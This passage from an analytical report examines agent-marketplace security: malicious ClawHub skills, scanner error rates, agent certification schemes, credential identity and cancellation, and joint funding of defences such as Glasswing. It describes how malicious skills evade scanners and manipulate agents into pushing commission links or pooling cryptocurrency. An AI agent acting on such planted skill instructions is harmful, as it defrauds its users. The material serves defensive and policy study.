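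Another skill hid its malware in a file with 22 megabytes of filler, which made the file too large for many scanners to process. The security company JFrog had publicly described the skill in March, but users could still download it in mid-May.

The remaining two did their harm through the agent's ordinary abilities. One posed as a financial adviser and made agents recommend products through links that earned its author a commission. The other had agents pool cryptocurrency for the launch of a new token, which the operator would buy first at the lowest price. A virus scanner would find little in either. In *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) compared existing methods with their own and report that some of the existing ones missed up to 89% of malicious skills whose threat lay in their instructions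 or in how their parts worked together.

OpenClaw deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them. We can't tell from five cases what share of malicious uploads got through, and Unit 42 doesn't say how many ClawHub blocked. The TradingView skills are still a bad sign for ClawHub's screening, because more than 300 earlier skills had used the same trick, which should have made it one of the easiest to recognise.

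*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, broader scan of 6,309 listings on ClawHub and another marketplace, skillsmp, carried out between 28 July and 25 August. The scanner classified 338 listings, or 5.4%, as malicious or suspicious. On a slightly broader measure, the rate was 3.6% on ClawHub and 6.6% on skillsmp. Roughly a third of the listings with any sign of a threat were openly published hacking tools, which security staff can use legitimately.

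ClawHub's 3.6% is lower than the 12% and 8% that Koi found in February, but this does not prove that screening worked, because the studies used different methods and samples. Koi counted the whole marketplace, while Pandey and colleagues left out the most popular skills and those that hardly anyone used.

Pandey and colleagues built the scanner they were testing and have not reported how many of its 338 flags were correct. They read 140 of the listings it had passed and found no missed threats, but with a sample of that size, up to about 2.1% of the passed listings, or about 125, could still be harmful. In that case, the scanner would have missed more than a quarter of the threats even if all its flags were correct.

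They also found that an honest skill can be risky. Seven in ten listings had at least one powerful capability, such as running commands or reading files. A skill's author can list the tools it uses, but only 12.7% of the listings with a readable header did so, and 59% of those lists were incomplete. Some 628 listings combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. The Frontier Model Forum describes a proposal to prohibit this combination. A marketplace could have people read all 628 listings.

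### Why a good scanner raises so many false alarms

Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 extensions and 1% of them are malicious. A scanner catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It catches 95 of the 100 malicious extensions and misses 5. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms are false.

The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of extensions that are malicious to begin with.

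| Malicious share of 10,000 extensions | Malicious ones caught | Malicious ones missed | Harmless ones flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 950 | 50 | 180 | 84% |
| 1% | 95 | 5 | 198 | 32% |
| 0.1% | About 10 | 0 or 1 | 200 | Under 5% |

The scanner is useful even when only 1% of extensions are malicious. If the marketplace removes everything it flags, the chance that a randomly chosen extension is malicious falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,900. For a user who installs ten, the chance of getting at least one malicious one falls from almost 10% to 0.5%. However, the developers of the 198 harmless extensions that were flagged lose users until somebody reviews their work.

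Real scanners may be much worse. In a marketplace of 10,000 skills, 100 of them concerning, the language-model scanner that Xiong and Zhang tested would find 61 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 1,850 others if its error rates stayed the same. Only about 3% of its flags would be correct. A marketplace cannot block skills on that basis, so it has to hire reviewers or show warnings. ClawScan rated 25,504 of the 67,453 skills suspicious, and users who see warnings on more than a third of skills will probably learn to ignore them.

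Requiring two scanners to agree would reduce false alarms. If both were as good as the one in the example and made unrelated errors, they would both flag 90 of the 100 malicious extensions and only 4 safe ones. But ClawHub's scanners look for different things, so requiring agreement there would let through most of what any one of them detects.

The arithmetic also assumes that attackers submit each extension only once. If each new version has an independent 5% chance of getting past the scanner, an attacker who submits 14 versions has a better than even chance of getting at least one through. Attackers uploaded hundreds of skills to ClawHub, so limiting uploads from new accounts could help as much as a more accurate scanner.

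### Who certifies agents now

AIUC-1, the standard from the insurance start-up AIUC, is the most developed certification scheme designed for agents. According to the auditing firm Schellman, AIUC first helps the developer close any gaps, then tests the agent for problems such as prompt injection, data leaks and unsafe use of tools, and Schellman carries out the final audit. Another auditor, Sensiba, says auditors review the agent's production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent is tested with thousands of hostile prompts. The certificate lasts 12 months and remains valid only if the agent is retested at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*.

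The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidance but does not certify agents. Its AI Risk Management Framework offers no direct route to a certificate, as the security executive Lenny Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. In February 2026, NIST began an initiative on standards for AI agents, which covers security and identity. NIST's guidance could still affect the market if buyers write it into contracts or courts use it to judge whether a developer was careful.

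From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of software and connected devices to show that their products meet its security requirements before selling them in the EU. The requirements include secure default settings, no known exploitable flaws and a process for supplying security updates. Most makers may assess their own products. The Act has stricter procedures for listed categories such as password managers and smart-home assistants, and some of those products need an outside assessor. An ordinary office agent is not on the list. Free skills that volunteers publish outside any commercial activity are exempt, and an agent that runs purely as an online service may also fall outside the Act.

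| | AIUC-1 | NIST's guidance | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | AIUC, then an accredited auditor | Nobody on NIST's behalf | Usually the maker, sometimes an outside body |
| What they test | The agent's behaviour, code and controls | Whatever a firm chooses to check | The product's security and the process for handling flaws |
| How often | Tests every three months, a full audit every year | No fixed schedule | Before sale and after a substantial change |
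| Who pays | The developer | Taxpayers for the guidance, firms for following it | The maker |
| What happens on failure | The developer must fix the gaps to be certified | No penalty | Authorities can order a fix, a withdrawal or a fine |

The Act's self-assessment is cheap enough to apply to thousands of products, but a buyer learns mainly that the maker has accepted legal responsibility for its claims. A false claim could be expensive if the authorities discover it, since the maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. AIUC-1 gives a buyer more evidence about the agent itself, but it is voluntary, so a careless developer can simply not apply.

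### When unsafe firms want the seal most

A voluntary certificate can attract the firms that least deserve it. Edelman tested this with TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites, using automated checks by the web-safety company SiteAdvisor for problems such as spam and unwanted software. By this measure, 5.4% of the 924 sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without it. Edelman found the same pattern after allowing for a site's popularity, and among sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms.

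TRUSTe relied largely on what applicants said about themselves, so an untrustworthy site could easily get the seal and had a good reason to want it. Edelman cites a report that TRUSTe withdrew only two seals in ten years. The company received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change its practices.

When an early version of the study appeared, TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed and that every site it certified had to make changes first. Both statements are consistent with Edelman's result, because rejecting some bad applicants is not enough if bad sites apply far more often than good ones. A stronger objection is that the seal covered privacy practices, while SiteAdvisor measured other things. A site could honour its privacy policy and still send hundreds of emails. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answers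 that users treat a seal as a sign of general good conduct.

TRUSTe's later record supports the criticism. In 2015 the US Federal Trade Commission settled a complaint that between 2006 and 2013 the company had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it had promised (FTC, 2015).

A rival seal, BBBOnLine, had stricter checks and did better. Of its 287 sites, 3 (1%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of uncertified sites, though with so few sites the difference could be due to chance. BBBOnLine required a satisfactory record of handling complaints and membership of a local business bureau. This made approval slow, and the scheme eventually closed to new applicants. Strict checks may therefore work but reach too few products to change the market much.

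ClawHub's screening is compulsory, so unsafe authors cannot opt out. But a wrong result can still mislead users. One of the malicious TradingView skills carried the label "Pass", and a user who would have been suspicious of an unchecked skill might have installed it.

### Who pays the certifier

AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this with the credit-rating agencies that, before the 2008 financial crisis, gave inflated ratings to the companies that paid them. Developers also choose their auditor and decide which agent to submit, so a company could certify its safest product and advertise the result as if it applied more broadly.

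AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on claims if they certified unsafe agents. One of them told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". But according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, a partner insurer backs the policies and AIUC earns commission on them, which weakens that incentive.

LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers would risk their own capital when they judged a developer. Changing how auditors are hired could also help. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned some factories in the Indian state of Gujarat pollution auditors paid from a central fund, while other factories hired their own as usual. The assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut pollution. AIUC-1 could adopt a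 similar rule without changing what auditors test.

### Passing a test that attackers can study

An agent can resist every attack in a certification test and still be vulnerable. If 1,000 attempts all fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker would need about 230 attempts for an even chance of success. This assumes the attacker's methods are no better than the tester's, but a determined attacker can learn what the test covers and try something else.

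A certifier can't require a perfect score either, because even the most resistant model in Gray Swan's contest failed in 0.5% of attempts. Against attacks of that quality, it would have less than a 1% chance of getting through 1,000 attempts without a failure. A useful certificate would therefore state how often attacks succeeded, how skilled the attackers were and what the agent could do once an attack succeeded.

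A test that changes often is harder to prepare for. Sensiba says AIUC updates its standard every quarter to reflect new research and incidents. Keeping some tests secret would also help, but outsiders would then find it harder to judge whether the tests are any good.

### Updates and small developers

If a developer releases a new version every two weeks, about six versions appear between quarterly tests. The certificate may remain valid even if one update gives the agent access to payments. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which model versions, tools and data an audit covered. Certifiers could require a new test whenever the model or the agent's permissions change, but exempt small corrections.

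Daily scanning solves only part of this problem at ClawHub. The skill that posed as a financial adviser fetched its recommendations from the author's website, so the author could change them without touching the files that ClawHub scanned. A new version of outside software could also make an approved skill dangerous without any action by the skill's author. In the August scan, 99% of the listings that depended on other software had at least one dependency that was not fixed to a particular version.

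More frequent testing costs more, which favours large firms. If certification cost a hypothetical $50,000 a year, a developer with $1 million in sales would spend 5% of its revenue on it, while one with $1 billion would spend 0.005%. A small developer may lose customers because it cannot afford the audit, even if its agent is safer. Certifiers could charge less for agents with narrow permissions, since these need less testing. That would give developers a reason to limit what their agents can do, but an agent that can spend money would still need the expensive tests, whatever the size of its developer.

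### What an identity check can show

A certificate or a ban is of little use if a publisher can return under another name. Xiong and Zhang found that 99.8% of ClawHub listings named an owner, but at the time of the January uploads that owner could be a GitHub account only a week old. Since June, each skill has carried a card showing its publisher and origin. OpenClaw says ClawHub verifies this information, but verification doesn't establish whether the publisher is honest.

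Identity checks can still cost attackers more than honest authors. Suppose an attacker earns $200 from each account before the marketplace bans it. If accounts are free, the attacker can keep opening new ones indefinitely. If every new publisher had to pass a $300 identity check, the attacker would lose $100 on each account, while an honest author would pay only once. Even one payment could deter a volunteer who earns nothing from a skill, so the marketplace might have to pay for the check for authors with a long public record. Attackers would also have more reason to steal established accounts, as Bitdefender believes some did on ClawHub.

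A digital signature can show that a file came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since. ClawHub had proposed signatures for skills but had not introduced them when Koc and colleagues wrote their paper. Signatures would make it harder to pass off an altered copy as the original, but a malicious author can still sign malware. Pandey and colleagues describe a similar limit in their own checks, which confirm that a package or an account exists but not that it is the one the author meant, so an attacker's lookalike package would pass.

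Agents need identities too if banks and websites are to treat them differently. If agents identified themselves through a protocol such as Poppy, a bank could refuse one whose certificate had lapsed, though it would also need to know which version of the agent the certificate covered. The bank would still need to watch for unusual payments from agents it recognised, because a deceived agent still identifies itself correctly and an attacker can use genuine credentials, as in the Drift theft.

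## Which defences have to be paid for jointly?

A firm that pays for all the harm its own agent causes still has little reason to build a defence that mostly protects everyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service could warn any website within seconds that a thief had copied an agent's credentials. It would cost $10 million a year and save each of 1,000 firms $30,000 a year in losses that the firm already bears. Together the firms would gain a net $20 million a year, but no firm would spend $10 million alone to save $30,000.

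If 400 firms split the bill, each would pay $25,000 and come out $5,000 ahead. A firm that didn't pay would come out $30,000 ahead if the warnings were public. The service could send its warnings only to members, but the stolen credentials would keep working on non-members' sites. Liability would not help, because in this example no firm passes its losses on to anyone.

Authority is a separate obstacle. A firm can cancel its own agent's credentials, but it cannot make a stranger's website respect the cancellation.

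### How far a firm's authority reaches

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's AI Safety Institute, sorts agent systems into three tiers by how much authority the parties share. In the simplest tier, one organisation governs every agent. For example, an insurer whose agents pass claims to one another can change or stop any of them. In a federation, several organisations accept the same rules, by agreement or because a platform sets them. None can stop a partner's agent directly, but the agreement can oblige the partner to stop it. In open environments, agents deal with strangers under no shared rules or operator.

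A firm can end up in an open environment without noticing. If the client in the travel example starts using an agent to answer email, the engineering firm's assistant will be exchanging messages with software that nobody at the firm has assessed. Reid and colleagues warn that this is easy to miss with systems built for human customers and suppliers.

### Identities, emergency stops and incident records

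The technical standards for agent credentials are mature, according to Reid and colleagues, but no widely trusted organisation issues the credentials. A commercial platform can vouch for its own agents but has no incentive to vouch for anyone else's. People who run an open-source agent on their own machines have no comparable issuer.

Reid and colleagues' model for a solution is Let's Encrypt, a free, automated service that issues the certificates websites use for encrypted connections. Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a web address, which software can do very cheaply. Agents would be harder to certify because each credential would have to lead back to a person or company. Otherwise, one owner could collect thousands of credentials. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers linked more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people.

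Cancelling a credential is harder than issuing one, because the issuer has to notify every bank and website that might accept it. Decentralised systems reduce this problem by using credentials that expire quickly. If a credential lasts 30 days and a thief copies it at a random moment, the thief can use it for 15 days on average. A one-hour credential cuts that to 30 minutes, but an agent that works for two weeks must then renew it more than 300 times, and the agent has to stop if the issuer is offline when a renewal is due.

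The second gap is the lack of an emergency stop. Salesforce and Salesloft could cancel the Drift tokens centrally, but nobody could centrally stop a failure spreading through several marketplaces, model hosts and identity providers. The parts exist separately. Stock exchanges pause trading during a crash, and software registries withdraw bad versions. But no standards body has brought the operators together, and it is unclear whether the law would protect an operator that stopped everyone's agents.

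That legal question could determine whether anyone uses the stop. Suppose a pause costs a marketplace $200,000 and everyone else $1.8 million, while stopping a real attack saves the marketplace $1 million and everyone else $49 million. A pause is worthwhile for the whole group if the chance of a real attack is above 4%, but for the marketplace alone only if it is above 20%. If its customers could sue it for their $1.8 million, a pause would cost the marketplace $2 million and save it at most $1 million, so it would lose money even if an attack were certain.

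The third gap, unshared knowledge of incidents, exists even when one organisation governs all its agents. Public databases mostly record harms that made the news and miss the subtler failures that firms find internally and don't disclose. A reporting duty could bring in some of these, but someone would still have to fund a body to collect the reports, compare them and warn the right people.

### Who would control a registry

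*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) treats these gaps as a collective-action problem. It points out that parties have the usual incentive to free-ride, and also that nobody, including regulators, sees enough of the system to design a defence for all of it.

They also make the weakest-link argument that winning over the largest firms may not be enough if one poisoned tool server can compromise every agent that connects to it. They therefore doubt that voluntary frameworks will provide adequate protection. The argument is stronger for some defences than for others. A website that refuses agents without valid credentials is partly protected from careless firms that never joined, but a poisoned tool server exposes careful users as well as careless ones.

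A registry of agent identities also has trouble getting started. Suppose joining costs a firm $10,000 a year and brings it $100 in benefits for every other member. With fewer than 100 members, no firm gains by joining, so the registry stays empty even if 1,000 firms would benefit from joining together. If firms joined one at a time and looked only at the current membership, a sponsor could bring the registry to 100 members by covering the loss each firm expected when it joined, for about $505,000 in total.

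Success creates the opposite problem, because a large membership can give the operator too much power. With 1,000 members, membership is worth $99,900 a year to each, so the operator could add a fee of almost $90,000 and members would still do better to stay. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that whoever runs the identity registry, or the dominant protocol for agents, may control who can enter much of the market. An operator that also sold agents could reject its rivals' agents or delay their credentials. Meta's Poppy protocol would raise this concern if banks came to require it and Meta controlled the rules.

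A non-profit operator with published rules, capped fees and an external appeals process would have less opportunity for such abuse. Letting several registries recognise one another's credentials would also help, although the least careful one would then weaken the rest.

### Ways to share the bill

Industry consortia are the most common arrangement so far. They can work when a few firms have a large stake. If ten big developers would each save $1.5 million from the $10 million warning service, they could pay $1 million each and still gain, even if everyone else used it for free. If three of them dropped out, the other seven could split the cost and still gain, but six could not.

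Several consortia formed in 2026, mostly to repair open-source software, which agents and almost everything else depend on. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) counts at least five initiatives announced within two months. Akrites' *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the supporters of Akrites, which the Linux Foundation runs. Athena, a group of about two dozen companies, merges duplicate reports and sends them to projects in batches. *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (SC Media, 2026) reports that by June Athena had processed over 20,000 findings and developed more than 2,000 patches.

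Members favour the defences they need themselves. Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat, concentrates on the software that Red Hat's business customers use. Charging customers makes Lightwell easier to fund, but gives Red Hat less reason to repair software that only non-customers use.

One company can also dominate a consortium, a concern Vaughan-Nichols (2026) raises in *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*. The chip maker NVIDIA started the alliance, which builds free defensive tools for software and AI agents, then moved it to the Linux Foundation in September. The move should reduce that risk if NVIDIA also gives up control over what the alliance builds.

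Public funding avoids the problem of firms refusing to pay. In July the US government launched Gold Eagle, a programme to create a clearing house for flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. The White House said the programme would use "existing authorities and resources", so it may have to compete for them with agencies' other work. For agent identities, Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body with government funding may be best placed to bring the parties together, but none has taken this on. Countries can free-ride too, since a service that American taxpayers fund would also protect users in Europe.

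A levy would make the industry pay instead. If agent developers had combined sales of $20 billion a year, a levy of 0.05% would raise the $10 million. A developer with $1 million in sales would owe $500. A flat levy would not reward careful developers, but one that rose with the permissions an agent requests would. Either levy would need a law, a definition of an agent that companies could not easily avoid, and some agreement on how to treat sales across borders.

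### The fund after Heartbleed

In 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the free encryption software OpenSSL that let attackers read data from the memory of web servers. Technology companies then funded the Core Infrastructure Initiative to help maintain OpenSSL. *Why the security monopoly model doesn't work for AI* (sarahbmyers) argues that the money arrived in moments of crisis and was never steady or large enough for such complex code. The essay calls the fund a stopgap that depended on the generosity of technology firms.

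That verdict comes from an argument for steadier funding rather than an audit, and we don't know how much worse OpenSSL would have fared without the money. But the pattern is what we would expect from the economic incentives. After a disaster, each company can see what the shared software is worth to it, and its customers are paying attention. As the memory fades, the benefit of contributing becomes less visible while the cost stays the same.

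OpenSSL's recent workload shows why steady funding matters. Its security team told Poireault in August 2026 that it was receiving roughly 70 reports and enquiries a month, up from about nine. A fund that had set its budget in a quiet year would have been badly short of staff.

### Project Glasswing and the repair backlog

Free access to defensive tools is the newest form of support. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects and reports flaws to the maintainers, who look after the code and are often unpaid.

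Flaws were soon being found faster than they were fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) break down Anthropic's published figures.

| Status on 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported as found by Anthropic, in total | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
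| In the ledger: duplicate or withdrawn | 2,073 |
| In the ledger: not yet sent to maintainers | 193 |
| In the ledger: sent to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| In the ledger: marked fixed | 217 |

Only about 4% of the valid findings that maintainers had received were marked fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, cites a more favourable figure from Anthropic's own dashboard, which counts 629 fixes among 5,087 reported flaws (12%), including fixes by maintainers who never replied to Anthropic. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may explain its harsh tone.

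Some of the backlog is new. Garrity (2026) reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that 2,096 findings were waiting with maintainers in September. More than half of the 4,866 waiting in November had therefore started waiting within the previous eight weeks, though exact waiting times are uncertain because the ledger is updated infrequently. Most of the flaws may also matter little to attackers. VulnCheck tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had used two.

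Large companies did better at patching their own products. In its first update on the project, Anthropic reported that a Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster. These are favourable examples from the project's sponsor, but they make economic sense. A company that repairs its own product has paid staff and keeps much of the benefit, while a volunteer who repairs shared code may have neither.

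People's time was the main limit. By October, Anthropic had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The new service lets maintainers request free scans and check the results themselves. Anthropic also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything.

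This moves much of the work to the people with the least money for it. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, published 34 reports from Anthropic. The curl team had decided that 19 were not security flaws, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine. If each of the 25 completed assessments took four hours, an invented figure, the team spent 100 hours on them and found six minor flaws.

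Duplicate reports add to maintainers' work. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May that different researchers were using the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws. A clearing house can save maintainers from each having to sort the duplicates, which makes it a better use of joint money than another scanner.

Careful checking before a report goes out seems to help. Cornelißen's own small project reported 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects, each with evidence maintainers could reproduce, and 80% now have fixes. These maintainers may have been unusually responsive, and nobody has tried this approach on tens of thousands of findings.

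AI could eventually do more of the repairs. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six complex flaws, and few of the patches worked fully. Some left part of the flaw unfixed, and others changed how the program behaved. Newer models may do better, and six difficult cases are weak evidence about routine repairs. For now, joint funds should pay for skilled reviewers as well as access to models.

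### What exists and who would have to agree

| Defence | Status in late 2026 | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Joint repair of open-source software | Athena is producing patches; Akrites has launched | Member companies, and maintainers who accept the patches |
| Government clearing house for flaws | The US has launched Gold Eagle | Federal agencies and private partners |
| Secure funding for software registries | Companies have pledged more money | The companies, every year |
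| Agent identities and cancellation | Standards exist, but no trusted common issuer | Agent developers, and the banks, marketplaces and websites that check credentials |
| Emergency stop across platforms | Design only | Platform operators, and lawmakers who can protect them from lawsuits |
| Shared record of internal failures | Design only | Deployers, developers and a body they trust with the data |
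| Levy on agent sales | Design only | Legislatures |

Firms have pledged more money to public software registries, the sites from which developers download code. Woollacott (2026), in *Firms pledge increased financial support for public package registries*, reports that the Open Source Security Foundation considers current funding inadequate as infrastructure and security costs rise. A pledge is weaker than a contract, and the Heartbleed fund is a reason to ask whether support will continue after the first payments end.

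Some of the groundwork for agent identities is in place. The Linux Foundation now hosts the two main protocols, one for connecting agents to tools and one for connecting them to each other. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues find that neither protocol specifies enforceable limits on what agents do or record-keeping good enough for an audit. When they wrote, NIST was still consulting on its proposal for agent identity in the United States.

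A cancellation service may be the easiest missing piece to start, because it doesn't need every developer's consent at first. A few large banks and marketplaces could agree to reject any credential on a shared list of stolen ones, which would give developers a reason to issue credentials that the list could cover. The group would need clear rules for adding and removing agents. Otherwise, competition authorities could reasonably suspect banks that offer their own agents of using the list to keep out rivals.
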